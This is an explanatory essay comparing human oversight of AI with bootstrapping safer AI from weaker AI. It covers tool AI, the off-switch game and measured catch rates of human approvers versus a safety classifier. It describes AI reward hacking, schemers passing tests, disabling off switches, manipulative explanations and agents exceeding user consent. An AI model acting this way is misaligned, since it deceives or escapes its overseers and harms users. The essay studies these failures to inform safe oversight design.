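# Keeping Humans in the Loop or Using Weaker AI to Build Safer AI: Two Routes to Safe Advanced AI

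## What are the two proposals, and what problem do they share?

AI safety researchers have two proposals for getting the benefits of powerful AI before anyone knows how to make an independently acting system safe. In the first, the AI informs, drafts and recommends, but people make most of the decisions. In the second, called bootstrapping, a weaker AI helps build a stronger and safer one. Both proposals took shape in the 2010s, when no AI system could do either job. Today the companies that develop the most capable models use them for much of their own research, so how to choose between the proposals or combine them has become a practical question.

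### One task, three arrangements

Suppose a company uses an AI system to keep its servers running. One night a machine begins to fail, and the system predicts that a restart would probably fix it. The company could require an engineer to read and approve the proposed restart before it happens. It could let the system restart the machine immediately while an engineer watches, with a switch that halts everything. Or it could let the system handle this fault and later ones with no one watching.

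The moment just before the restart is a decision point, a step at which someone or something allows, changes or refuses an action. If the action waits there until a person approves it, the design has a human in the loop. If the system acts on its own while a person watches and can intervene, the human is on the loop. When the engineer does nothing, the restart waits in the first design but goes ahead in the second.

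An autonomous AI chooses and carries out long series of actions without waiting for approval. A system with a person on the loop may already be autonomous in this sense, since the person can interrupt it but doesn't have to approve its actions. Most real arrangements mix different levels of oversight. A company might let its system read logs freely, restart single machines under supervision, and delete data only with a person's approval.

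### Wanting the work before trusting the worker

The company would not need a night shift if it knew that the system had the right goals. An AI system is called aligned if it pursues what its developers or users intend. For example, a hotel owner who asks a new manager to cut the electricity bill wants the lights off in empty rooms but the kitchen freezers left on. A manager who understands this without a list of exceptions, and acts on it, is aligned with the owner in the everyday sense.

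Reward hacking is a fairly crude failure of alignment, in which a system scores well on a measure without doing what its designers wanted the measure to capture. A call-centre worker whose bonus depends on the number of calls he closes may hang up on difficult customers, and a server system trained to keep alarms rare may learn to switch them off. Scheming is harder to see because it means covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective, like a bookkeeper who keeps perfect accounts for years because he is waiting for sole control of the bank account.

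The bookkeeper is also the reason why testing alone may not settle the question. Until the day he empties the account, his books look like an honest man's. In terms of probability, a passed test changes the odds that a system is scheming only by the ratio between two pass rates:

odds after the test = odds before × (chance that a schemer passes ÷ chance that an aligned system passes)

In a hypothetical example, engineers start by thinking there is a 10% chance that their AI system is scheming. An aligned system passes their test 99% of the time, and a scheming one passes 95% of the time because it can recognise when it is being tested. After a pass, the chance that the system is scheming falls only to about 9.6%. Repeating the test adds little if a scheming system that passed once would pass again for the same reason.

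Both proposals address the same problem, which is that people want to use capable AI before they can verify that it has the right goals. Leaving decisions to people limits the harm a mistake can do. If an engineer must approve every restart, for example, a misaligned system can carry out only the restarts she approves. In bootstrapping, people try to verify the system's goals by using a weaker system, which they can more or less check, to help them examine and train the one they can't.

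### Tools, oracles, genies and sovereigns

The philosopher Nick Bostrom sorted possible advanced systems into four types in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. *Superintelligence 15*, Katja Grace's summary for an online reading group that year, defines three of them. An oracle only answers questions. A genie carries out a high-level command and then waits for another. A sovereign acts autonomously in the world to pursue objectives that may be long-range. The fourth type, the tool, is like ordinary software and does a job without pursuing goals of its own. On the servers, a tool might plot disk errors, an oracle would tell the engineer which machine to restart when she asked, a genie would restart it on her order, and a sovereign would keep the whole site running year after year.

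Grace classified the types by how far a system acts on a set of preferences and by how far people have an ongoing say in what it does. The types don't fit neatly into this scheme, since an oracle could be a tool or a goal-directed agent that can act only through its answers. Bostrom himself thought there was only a fine line between genies and sovereigns. A genie given a command like "keep the site up", for example, could spend years obeying it. He also held that each type could more or less emulate the others, so they differ as approaches to control but hardly at all in what they could ultimately do. Grace pointed out that even an AI doing an ordinary office job on its own would count as a sovereign.

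The proposal to leave decisions to people means using only tools, oracles, or tightly controlled genies. Bostrom discussed a genie that describes what it will do before doing it. Requiring a person to approve that preview puts a human in the loop.

### From AL0 to AL5

Bostrom's types describe whole systems. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) gives a finer scale, from 0 to 5, for how much of a particular task AI does. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, used it to rate more than sixty tasks that make up the work of a frontier AI company. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, then used the scale for an index of its own research. *AI is now building AI*, Raj's news report on that index, gives the levels as AL0 to AL5, for "automation level". The last column below applies these levels to the server example.

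| Level | Name | Division of the work | On the servers |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL0 | Not used | AI adds nothing | Engineers find and fix the fault themselves |
| AL1 | Marginal | AI is handy now and then, for instance for lookups | An engineer asks a chatbot what an error code means |
| AL2 | Assists | AI speeds up parts of the task; a person mostly drives and reviews everything | AI drafts a repair script, which the engineer reads line by line |
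| AL3 | Collaborates | AI does large chunks under close direction; a person makes the calls and joins the pieces | AI tests several explanations; the engineer picks one and asks for a fix |
| AL4 | Leads | AI completes most of the task from a high-level request; a person supervises, corrects course and approves outputs | The engineer asks for a faster site and checks what comes back |
| AL5 | Autonomous | AI works end to end with little or no human involvement | AI detects the slowdown, repairs it and puts the repair live |

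The person's job changes most between AL3 and AL4. When AI collaborates (AL3), she still chooses each step and has to understand the pieces well enough to fit them together, but when AI leads (AL4), she states a goal and judges the result. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) describes a case that roughly fits AL4. A routine upgrade had started crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, and an engineer gave Claude some text about the incident and access to the computing cluster. In about two hours, Claude tried one environment setting after another, isolated an obscure debugging flag, reproduced the crash and confirmed a fix. Anthropic estimated that the same work would take a person two to three days.

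An AL5 system would do that job without help and, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, would also identify the problem and deploy the solution. Anthropic reported no AL5 work in any area it measured in August 2026, though it rated 26% of its AI research and development at AL4.

The levels measure who does the work, which is not quite the same as who decides. A task at AL4 has a person in the loop if she must approve the output before it goes live, but she may not have been involved in several hundred smaller choices that shaped it. The boundaries between ratings are also imprecise, and Epoch AI calls its own ratings "quite subjective".

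### Bootstrapping

Bootstrapping begins with an AI system that people can still check, at least roughly. They use it to help build, train or test a stronger successor. For example, it might grade the successor's answers or search records of the successor's behaviour for signs of scheming. If the successor then seems safe enough, it does the same job for the system after it, and so on. The scheme is attractive because nobody has to prove that the first AI is safe, but this also means that a flaw nobody notices at one step can pass into the next. The developers are betting that people and the current AI together can judge and shape the next one better than people could alone.

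"Weaker" here means less capable than the successor, though a weaker AI may still be better than any person at many things. The term is unrelated to "weak AI", the philosopher John Searle's 1980 name for the view that computers are useful tools for studying the mind. Searle contrasted this with "strong AI", the view that a suitably programmed computer literally has a mind.

### How the proposals developed

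The idea of machines building better machines is decades older than any plan for doing it safely. In 1965, the British statistician I. J. Good wrote that "an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines", and he expected the process to leave human intelligence far behind. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (Conitzer, 2026) takes his line as the starting point for recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system creates a better one, which creates a better one still. Good called the first ultraintelligent machine the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. He came close to proposing bootstrapping, because he relied on the machine to supply the means of controlling it.

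The modern case for leaving decisions to people goes back to a May 2011 conversation about the Singularity Institute, a small charity that worked on the dangers of advanced AI. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, was questioning Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. In their edited record of the conversation, Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011), Karnofsky suggested that a computer able to calculate the results of different actions could report them rather than act on them. He compared it to Google Maps, which works out a route and changes it on request but leaves the driving to the driver. Tallinn replied that someone could easily connect such a program to another one that carried out its answers. Karnofsky then used the term "Oracle AI", but a year later, in a public essay on the Institute, he called the idea "tool AI" and contrasted it with AI that acts as an agent.

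Detailed designs for bootstrapping began to appear in about 2014, mostly from Paul Christiano, who later joined OpenAI. In his best-known scheme, a person works with several copies of an AI assistant to supervise the training of a stronger assistant. Copies of the stronger assistant then help the person supervise the next round of training. This is an early form of scalable oversight, a term for methods that let a weaker judge supervise work it could not check unaided.

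In 2022 Jan Leike, who led alignment research at OpenAI, proposed the more modest goal of building an AI that was good at alignment research and aligned enough for people to use it. People might then not need to solve alignment for far more capable systems themselves. Alignment research done largely by AI agents is called automated alignment research. OpenAI adopted the plan the same year, and in 2023 it formed a team under Leike and Ilya Sutskever to build a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher. The company dissolved the team in 2024, and Leike went to Anthropic.

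Others continued to pursue the plan after the team ended. In April 2026 Anthropic published a project in which Claude agents investigated whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one, a question central to bootstrapping. Conitzer, a computer scientist, says that automating alignment research is a popular idea among safety-minded people in and around the frontier companies. He would welcome some help from AI, but thinks full automation is close to a contradiction in terms, because building the automated researcher would be the last alignment work that people did.

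Outsiders can only partly check how close the companies are to that point. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, found that Anthropic was developing its models around twice as fast as a year before, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said METR also concluded that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

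### Keeping the decisions while AI builds the successor

A developer can combine the two proposals by bootstrapping while keeping people at some of the decision points. In Anthropic's April project, the agents designed every experiment, while people chose the problem and wrote the rubric for scoring the results. Anthropic describes a possible future with a similar division of work, in which AI does most AI development and people still set the research directions and judge the results.

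The handoff is the transfer of work, review and decisions in AI development from people to AI agents, and these can move at different speeds. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, from September 2026, treats the share of research done by AI and the oversight of AI agents as separate things to measure. Mint reported that on the company's most-used internal platform, an automated monitor screens every action of some 30,000 agents before it takes effect. A separate system reviews their activity afterwards and passes about 50 cases a week to people. Automated systems therefore make nearly all the decisions about whether an agent's action goes ahead.

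When a person does make the decision, how much this helps depends on her catch rate, the share of dangerous or wrong proposals that she stops. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough, lowers that rate. Conitzer asks whether a judge deciding on bail will ever overrule an opaque program that labels the defendant "high-risk", and he expects people to find it even harder to resist a superhuman AI's claims about its more capable successor. They might lose track of what was happening and let the process continue because the AI argued that doing so was safe.

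An institution can also make a decision non-delegable, which means committing in advance that people will make it, however good the machine's advice becomes. For example, a company might let AI agents write a successor's code, run its tests and draft the safety report, but still require named people to decide whether to start training it.

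## Why might an AI that leaves most decisions to people be easier to make safe?

The argument for leaving decisions to people is that it lowers the standard an AI has to meet before anyone can use it. If an AI will run something alone for years, its developer has to get its goals right beforehand, even for situations nobody has imagined. The developer doesn't have to get the goals as exactly right if the AI only makes proposals for people to accept or refuse. Each part of this argument depends on an assumption that could be false.

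### What the arrangement saves

Suppose a hospital uses an AI to schedule its operating theatres, and an urgent case forces it to move a planned operation. To choose which one to move, the AI would need a way to weigh a painful hip against a delayed biopsy, a patient who has fasted since midnight, a surgeon who goes on leave on Thursday, and other considerations that nobody could list completely. If the AI only lists the possible swaps and their effects, a manager can choose one using her own values, without having to write them down for every case. This assumes that she understands the options and that the list contains a good one.

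The AI's task can also end when it has produced the list. A system that must keep the theatres running for ten years has some reason to protect its computers and budget, because it can't do the job without them, but one that ranks Tuesday's swaps and then stops gains little from protecting them. This only helps if the AI has no aims that outlast the task, and training might have produced one that carries over from one task to the next. Some of the hospital's work also may not divide into pieces this small.

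The manager can prevent the harm from a bad proposal by refusing it, but only if she recognises that it is bad and the harm would come from carrying it out. If the AI sends patients' records to an outside service while it works out the schedule, the harm happens before she sees the proposed schedule.

Her refusals also show the developers what to correct. If she keeps rejecting schedules that move children's operations to the evening, they learn of a preference that nobody put in the specification. But they have to understand why she refused, and they have to correct the schedules the AI proposes as well as its descriptions of them, or it may end up proposing bad schedules that look good.

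Finally, people work slowly, which limits how quickly a fault can do harm. If a fault makes every proposed swap wrong and the manager can review twenty an hour, the hospital makes at most twenty wrong changes in the first hour, even if she misses them all. An AI acting alone across a chain of hospitals might make ten thousand. This protection lasts only as long as the hospital doesn't let her approve swaps in batches. It is also the only part of the argument that would hold even if she knew nothing about scheduling.

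### Karnofsky's tool AI

The best-known version of the argument is in Karnofsky's *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012), the essay that followed his conversation with Tallinn. Karnofsky began with his doubts about the alternative, which was the Institute's hope for a theory that would let someone write a safe goal for a superintelligent agent. He asked readers to suppose that the Institute had succeeded by its own standards and that a hundred of the world's ablest people had checked the proof. He still put the chance of catastrophe above 90% once someone switched the agent on.

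He admitted that he had no tight argument for that figure. His main reason was that complex plans usually fail without feedback, and an all-powerful agent would allow no trial run. He also quoted Wei Dai, a computer engineer, as saying that even after decades of practice, cryptographers still discover that a proof of security was wrong, or that it had formalised the wrong idea of security.

Karnofsky's alternative, a tool, differs from an agent by a single instruction. Both calculate which action would maximise some quantity, given their data. The agent then carries out that action, while the tool summarises the calculation for a user, including the action's likely effects and other actions that score well. He thought programmers could leave out the execution step because software has to score its options before it can carry one out. He found this plausible for artificial general intelligence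 too, though he was not highly confident.

A tool in this sense differs from the oracles in earlier discussions, as Karnofsky understood them. Some writers pictured an agent with its own goals that people had locked in a box, and others pictured one carefully designed to want to answer helpfully. Building the second kind would probably be as hard as writing a safe goal for any other agent. A tool has no goal about the world, so it has no motive to deceive. It could still misread a question and rank the worst option first, but only by mistake.

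He also expected tools to gain some freedom over time. A tool might start with a fixed set of data and recommend collecting more, and people could stop reviewing particular steps once experience had shown that those steps worked. He thought a powerful tool could help people work out how to build a safe agent, which brings his proposal close to bootstrapping. The Institute's director, Luke Muehlhauser, read a draft and agreed that the Institute had not answered the point about tools clearly in writing.

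Tallinn's objection still applies, since anyone can connect a tool to a program that carries out its answers. Keeping a system in tool mode therefore depends on the people who deploy it as well as on its design.

### Drexler's AI services

Karnofsky said little about how a collection of tools could do everything people want from a general AI. Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) proposes a way, called Comprehensive AI Services. General intelligence would belong to a large collection of services, most doing one limited task each and others developing new services. Some of the services may be agents, but none has to pursue a broad goal of its own.

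Drexler's main example is language translation. A superb translation system might need extensive knowledge of history, chemistry and human psychology, but its task still ends once it has translated the text. Drexler argued that stronger optimisation makes such a system safer, because any computation it spends on something else, such as planning to take over the world, lowers its score.

He applied the same reasoning to AI development, where many people had expected one agent to rewrite itself until it became superintelligent. His argument is short:

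- Advances in AI let people automate human tasks a little at a time.
- The parts of AI research that people still do are human tasks.
- So advances in AI will let people automate those parts too.

AI research can be automated without a system that improves itself. One program can search for better network designs while others prepare training data or test the results, and the technology improves even though each program stays the same. By 2019, programs had already discovered new network structures and training algorithms, though people still had to define what the programs searched through. Drexler described agents as "useful products, not necessary components" of automated AI research.

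He thought people could keep control of this process without slowing it much. If a person takes part in the research itself, everyone may have to wait for her. But she can also set its objectives and judge its results, or watch its resource use and products for signs of danger, and she can do either outside the fast loop. He thought basic research needed little oversight, since new algorithms don't affect the world until someone applies them. Applications need much more, but overseeing them is part of the work, because it is how developers find out what people want.

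Drexler showed that automating AI research doesn't logically require a single autonomous agent, though developers may still use one. Automation has so far spread task by task, largely as he expected, but much of it now runs through general-purpose agents like those on Anthropic's internal platform. An agent that can run code on a large computing cluster can also do harm during basic research, before any product exists.

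Drexler saw "no bright line" between safe services and unsafe agents. Several harmless services might together behave like an agent nobody designed, and anyone could use development services to build a dangerous agent on purpose.

### What is it worth to wait for a person?

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) uses a small mathematical model to show when a machine has a reason to let people overrule it. In the model, a robot that aims to do what is best for a person is considering one action. She knows the action's value to her, U, but the robot can only estimate it. The robot can act at once, switch itself off for a value of zero, or propose the action and wait while she decides whether to allow it.

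If the robot doesn't wait, the best it can do is to act when the expected value is positive and switch off otherwise. If it waits for a perfectly rational person, she allows the action when U is positive and stops it when U is negative. So the two choices are worth:

without waiting: max(E[U], 0)

waiting: E[max(U, 0)]

Here E means the average over everything the robot thinks possible. Waiting is never worth less than deciding alone, because the person picks the better outcome in each case while the robot has to make one choice for all of them. Waiting is worth more whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad.

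A robot's uncertainty about the value of an action gives it a reason to wait for human review. Suppose an action is worth +10 with probability 0.9 and −50 with probability 0.1. Acting at once yields 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4 on average. Waiting for a perfect reviewer, who approves the action when it is good and blocks it when it is bad, yields 0.9 × 10 = 9 on average. If the robot were instead certain that the action was worth exactly 4, the reviewer would add nothing, since she would always approve it.

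Real reviewers make mistakes, so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues modelled a person who errs more often when less is at stake. She approves an action with probability 1/(1 + e^(−U/β)), where a larger β means more errors. The table shows the results of this rule and some simpler ones for the same example, without counting any loss from delay.

| Reviewer | Good actions approved | Bad actions stopped | Value of waiting | Gain over acting |
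|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 100% | 100% | 9 | +5 |
| Misses half the bad actions | 100% | 50% | 6.5 | +2.5 |
| Makes some errors (β = 10) | 73% | 99% | 6.5 | +2.5 |
| Approves everything | 100% | 0% | 4 | 0 |
| Makes many errors (β = 50) | 55% | 73% | 3.6 | −0.4 |
| Tosses a coin | 50% | 50% | 2 | −2 |

A reviewer who stops nearly every bad action but also refuses a quarter of the good ones is worth about as much as one who misses half the bad actions and lets all the good ones through. If she approves every good action, stops bad ones at rate c and costs d in delay, the gain from waiting is:

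5c − d

If the delay lowers the payoff by 1, the reviewer has to stop more than a fifth of the bad actions to be worth consulting. If it lowers the payoff by more than 5, even a reviewer who stops every bad action isn't worth consulting. If the reviewer also refuses a share f of the good actions, the gain from consulting her falls to 5c − 9f − d, where c is the share of bad actions she stops and d is the loss from the delay. Whether consulting people is worthwhile therefore depends largely on what share of bad actions they actually catch.

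For a robot whose estimate of U follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derived a general formula:

gain from waiting = σ² × E[π′(U)] − |μ| × Pr(C)

The term π′(U) measures how steeply the person's chance of approving rises as the action gets better, and Pr(C) is the chance that she overrules the robot's best guess. Waiting is therefore more valuable when the robot is uncertain and the person has good judgement, and less valuable when she overrules a confident robot for no good reason. The paper's example is a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool with no one else on board. The car has little doubt about what it should do and the toddler's judgement is poor, so it would be irresponsible to give the child an off switch.

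Making a robot as uncertain as possible would make it less useful. In the paper's simulations, a robot that was more uncertain than the evidence justified had a stronger reason to wait but produced less value for its user, and the loss grew when it had more actions to choose from. A robot with too little uncertainty, however, is hard to correct. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reports a related result for a robot that learns a person's preferences from what she communicates. If her rationality is limited, the robot will leave its switch alone only if it is uncertain, and even then uncertainty may not be enough. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) also assumes that a robot can't always trust the person to be rational.

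These models assume that the robot already aims to benefit the person, which is much of what developers want to achieve. A scheming system has a different objective, so it lacks this reason to wait for a person's decision. A hospital or company can still use the arithmetic to work out what a review is worth to it, whatever the system's objective, but something outside a scheming system has to make it wait. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also acknowledged the limitation that the person is the robot's only source of information about U. If the robot could learn about U elsewhere, it might do better to disable the switch, find out, and then decide.

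### Can a tool explain a plan without steering the reader?

In the off-switch game, the person knows what the action is worth, but a manager who reads an AI's proposal knows mostly what the proposal contains. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Singularity Institute, built his 2012 reply to Karnofsky around this difference. He argued that "Show the user a plan" is harder to program than it sounds. The program can't examine every possible plan, so it needs some idea of what the user wants to guide its search. It then has to select what information to show the user.

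Google Maps can show its answer as a line on a map, but a chess program's full reason for moving a pawn is a tree of billions of positions. If a system proposes a DNA sequence whose protein should cure cancer, nobody can check the claim by reading the sequence. The program therefore needs a model of its reader and a standard for a good explanation, and Yudkowsky thought the obvious standards would all go wrong. If the program scores explanations by how well things turn out, a useful lie scores higher than the truth. If it scores them by the accuracy of its predictions, it can make self-fulfilling predictions. In an example he took from another writer, a patient who asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease reads that he will certainly die soon, despairs, and ends his life, making the prediction correct.

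Yudkowsky concluded that building a safe tool would take much the same research as building a safe agent, though he didn't claim it was impossible. Stuart Armstrong's *Tools versus agents*, another reply to Karnofsky, reached a similar conclusion: "the summary ability is nearly the entirety of the problem." People can't pick the best of several summaries of a plan unless they already know the plan. They could train the system on small problems where they do know the plan, but its skill at summarizing might not carry over to plans that change the whole world.

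Karnofsky had already given part of an answer by pointing out that a tool is scored on its plan and not on the user's reaction. Drexler made the point more precise. Suppose a plan would be worth 10 if a client followed it. A candid description persuades half of all clients, and a glossy one persuades 90%. If developers score the advice by its results, the candid description averages 0.5 × 10 = 5 and the glossy one averages 0.9 × 10 = 9, so optimisation favours the glossy one. If they score it by what would happen if the client accepted the plan, both get 10, and the system gains nothing by manipulating her.

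This removes a motive to mislead, but it doesn't produce a good explanation. Both descriptions score 10, so choosing between them requires some other standard, which is what Yudkowsky and Armstrong were asking for. The safer scoring also helps only if developers use it. A system that learns from users' ratings gets credit for advice that users like, which is closer to the scoring that rewards gloss. Drexler himself expected competition to favour appealing advice over sound advice.

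### Harm before a decision, and between decisions

Reviewing an AI's final proposal doesn't control what the AI does while working it out. Bostrom raised this objection to tool AI in *Superintelligence*. A powerful search can satisfy its instructions in a way nobody intended. He described an experiment in which a program had to evolve an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal, without a component that engineers would normally use. The program turned its circuit board into a radio receiver that picked up signals from nearby computers. That was harmless, but a more sophisticated search also has to plan how to find the answer, and its plan might include acquiring more computers or preventing interruptions.

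Karnofsky answered that a tool takes its data as fixed. If more data would help, it reports this and waits. Drexler added that developers can limit a system's information, memory and computing power from outside, without understanding how it works inside. Both answers are good for a search that runs as a self-contained calculation, but weaker for a system that has to run code, visit websites or order experiments to get its result. Each of those is an action, so a single decision at the end comes too late, and the people in charge also need to make decisions along the way.

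Even with more decision points, a harmful plan can consist of steps that each look harmless. Armstrong pointed out that a disastrous plan would be a list of small jobs, such as funding a laboratory or emailing a politician, rather than an instruction to "kill all humans." Reviewing steps one at a time does block crude plans, since people would stop a plan to kill them one by one after the first few deaths. But if the AI ranks plans by what they would achieve in practice, it will give a low rank to any plan that people would interrupt. The top-ranked plans will be those that people would never want to stop, or would want to stop only when it was too late.

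Drexler's scoring rule also helps, because it ranks plans by what they would achieve if people carried them out in full. The chance that people would interrupt a plan therefore doesn't lower its rank. A terrible plan may then appear on the list in a form that people can recognize as terrible and reject.

When a harmful plan still looks innocent, repeated review helps only if the steps give the reviewer separate chances to spot the problem. Suppose a plan has twenty steps and a reviewer has a 2% chance of noticing something wrong at each. If those chances are independent, she catches the plan about a third of the time. If every step looks innocent for the same reason, her chance stays near 2% however many steps she reads. It is better to show her the whole plan along with a record of earlier steps. Drexler would also have rival AI systems criticise the plan and propose alternatives, which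 works only if they don't collude.

### Are people safe with new powers?

So far we have assumed that the reviewer has good values and is limited only by what she can understand. Wei Dai later questioned that assumption. He argued that people, like machine learning systems, can fail badly in unfamiliar situations, because their moral instincts developed in a narrow range of circumstances and power or manipulation can corrupt their values.

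One of his examples is a computer game in which creatures that seem to have feelings have evolved by accident. May the player shut the game down? Does it matter if she saves it first, or if she saves it but never means to resume? Leaving the game running could also be wrong, because it might use resources that could do more good elsewhere. When an AI offers people choices no one has ever faced, no one has reason to trust their judgement about those choices, even if the AI describes every option honestly.

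One reader replied that instinct is often the better guide. When a grand theory calls for killing a whole class of people to bring about a golden age, people should trust their instinct that this is wrong over the theory. Wei Dai came to think that instinct and reflection should check each other.

Christiano replied that developers can train the people who supervise an AI's learning to do it better. Developers can't replace the people whose wishes the AI is supposed to serve, so for them he suggested better institutions and AI designed to help people clarify what they want. Wei Dai was willing to consider moving some power from people to AI systems that are safe by design, which goes against the proposal.

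I think his objection is strongest against leaving people with vast and unfamiliar choices. A hospital manager who swaps two operations is making a kind of decision hospitals have made for decades, and she can usually correct a mistake the next day. The objection also doesn't favour autonomy in general, because an AI that learned its values from people may have learned their faults too, and if it then acts alone, people lose the chance to change their minds.

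### When reviewers cannot fully understand the system

Most of these difficulties get worse as AI becomes more capable. However, not knowing how an AI reached an answer is different from not knowing what will happen if people act on it. Nobody can follow the reasoning that led to the protein's sequence, but a laboratory can make the protein and find out what it does. Such a trial lets people reject a bad proposal without understanding the AI at all, provided that the trial is safe and would reveal the harm.

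The slower pace and the limits on access are the most reliable safeguards when people can't confirm what an AI is aiming for. An AI can't move money if it has no means to, whatever its reasoning, and if a company changes one server a day, a bad change reaches only one server on the first day. Bounded tasks also remain useful when something outside the AI sets the boundary. A boundary that exists only in the AI's training gives much less assurance, since people can't confirm that the AI has no aims beyond the task.

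People can judge decisions case by case only while they can get a trustworthy account of what each option would do. For the theatre schedule, they can check the AI's account against the hospital's own records. For a national economic plan, they might have only the AI's forecast, and then they would be applying their values without knowing what they were really choosing. Learning from refusals is the most fragile part, because reviewers who can judge only how a proposal looks will teach the AI which proposals look acceptable.

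In the worked example, all this lowers c, the share of bad actions that the reviewer stops, and leaves d, the loss from delay, unchanged. If c reaches zero and she still approves everything, the review loses d and achieves nothing. She can still refuse everything, but that would be a poor policy here because acting is worth 4 on average and refusing is worth zero. If the bad outcome were −500 instead of −50, acting would be worth −41, and refusing everything would be better even though she couldn't tell a good proposal from a bad one.

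## How often do people catch an AI's dangerous actions?

An approval rate alone is little evidence of how well people review requests. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 97% of its requests for permission to run a command or take some other action. If 97% of the requests are harmless, a perfect reviewer would approve 97% of them, but so would a careless reviewer who refused 3% at random. Measuring the catch rate requires mixing dangerous requests in with harmless ones and counting how many of the dangerous ones people refuse.

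### One dangerous command per session

Until August 2026, Claude Code by default waited for the user's approval before it ran a command or changed a file, so it had a human in the loop. That month Anthropic began making "auto mode" the default. In auto mode, a separate AI model, the classifier, allows or blocks the agent's proposed actions. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment comparing the two kinds of review.

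Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew someone was evaluating them, but not that the study was about approvals. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no harm because only the displayed text had changed.

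Of the 1,053 testers, 143 refused the command, a catch rate of 13.6%. The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier did equally well throughout. In the off-switch example, a reviewer who approves every good action adds 5c − d, where c is the catch rate and d is the loss from delay. At a catch rate of 13.6%, the reviewer adds 0.68 − d, so the review is worse than none if d is greater than 0.68.

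Habit probably explains much of the decline, but perhaps not all of it. The testers who reached fifty prompts may have clicked fastest from the start, and Anthropic doesn't say whether it chose the position of each command at random. The position also affects the overall figure of 13.6%, which is much closer to 17% than to 5%, so most testers probably saw the command fairly early. An engineer who answers prompts all day may be closer to the 5% rate for most of it.

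### Would a person add anything to the classifier?

A company could require both reviewers to approve a command before running it. Anthropic reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that testers approved, and testers refused 6 that the classifier allowed. The other numbers are calculated by subtraction.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
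| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The classifier and the testers both caught 137 commands, and at least one of them caught 943, or 89.6%. Adding a person to the classifier therefore raises the catch rate by little more than half a percentage point. Testers did worse on the commands the classifier missed, where a second reviewer is most useful. They caught only 6 of those 116, about 5%, compared with nearly 15% of the ones it blocked. If they had done equally well on both groups, they would have caught about 16 of the 116, but some commands presumably look harmless to any reader.

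Users should have an advantage over the classifier in judging whether they agreed to an action. *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, published by Anthropic in March 2026, reports a test of the classifier on 52 real actions in which Claude had done more than the user wanted. The classifier missed 17% of them. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, it recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to the action. For example, a user might ask Claude to tidy up a proposed code change, and Claude might overwrite the project's history to do it. The user would know that she never meant that. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so the experiment gave them little chance to use this kind of knowledge.

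### How typical were the testers?

Anthropic had an interest in the result because it was defending a change to its own product. It also chose the dangerous commands and doesn't list them. It doesn't report how often the testers refused harmless commands, which would have helped show whether they refused the few dangerous ones through care or luck. The classifier rarely blocks harmless actions, at least on Anthropic's own work, where it blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions.

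The testers had no code or data of their own to lose, and someone guarding her own database might read more carefully. But people who know they are being evaluated also have a reason to take extra care. Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged, and had a model grade the harm in each. Among sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This evidence is weaker than the experiment because people who keep manual approval may do different work, but it doesn't suggest that ordinary users review much better than the testers did.

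The experiment tested only decisions about whether to allow a single command in the middle of other work. An engineer who has until tomorrow to decide on a release, by contrast, can read the test results and ask a colleague. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. In March it also conceded that auto mode was arguably a step backwards for anyone who carefully checked every action.

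### Single prompts and whole plans

Claude can also show users a plan before it starts work. Users reject 39% of these plans, compared with 3% of single permission requests. A plan describes what users will get, mostly in words they might use themselves, whereas they get a permission prompt partway through the work and it covers one technical step. People may therefore be better at reviewing what an AI should do than how it should do it.

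The two percentages don't prove this, because not every rejection is about danger. A user may turn down a safe plan because she prefers a different layout, or because reading it made her realise she had asked for the wrong thing. If 39% of plans and 3% of commands contained something the user wanted to change, reviewing both with the same care would produce these figures. A fairer test would put the same dangerous step into a plan for some people and into a single prompt for others, and compare how often each group caught it.

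People are most involved in planning. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. On average, users made about 70% of the planning decisions and 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change and which commands to run. These figures are rough because an AI model read the transcripts and judged who had made each decision. They also show a limit of reviewing plans. A plan to delete old backups may be sensible, but the agent can still pick the wrong folder when carrying it out.

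### From approving to watching

Many people stop approving each step as they get used to an agent. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), new users let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people who had used it for around ten sessions. A turn is the work Claude does before it stops or someone stops it.

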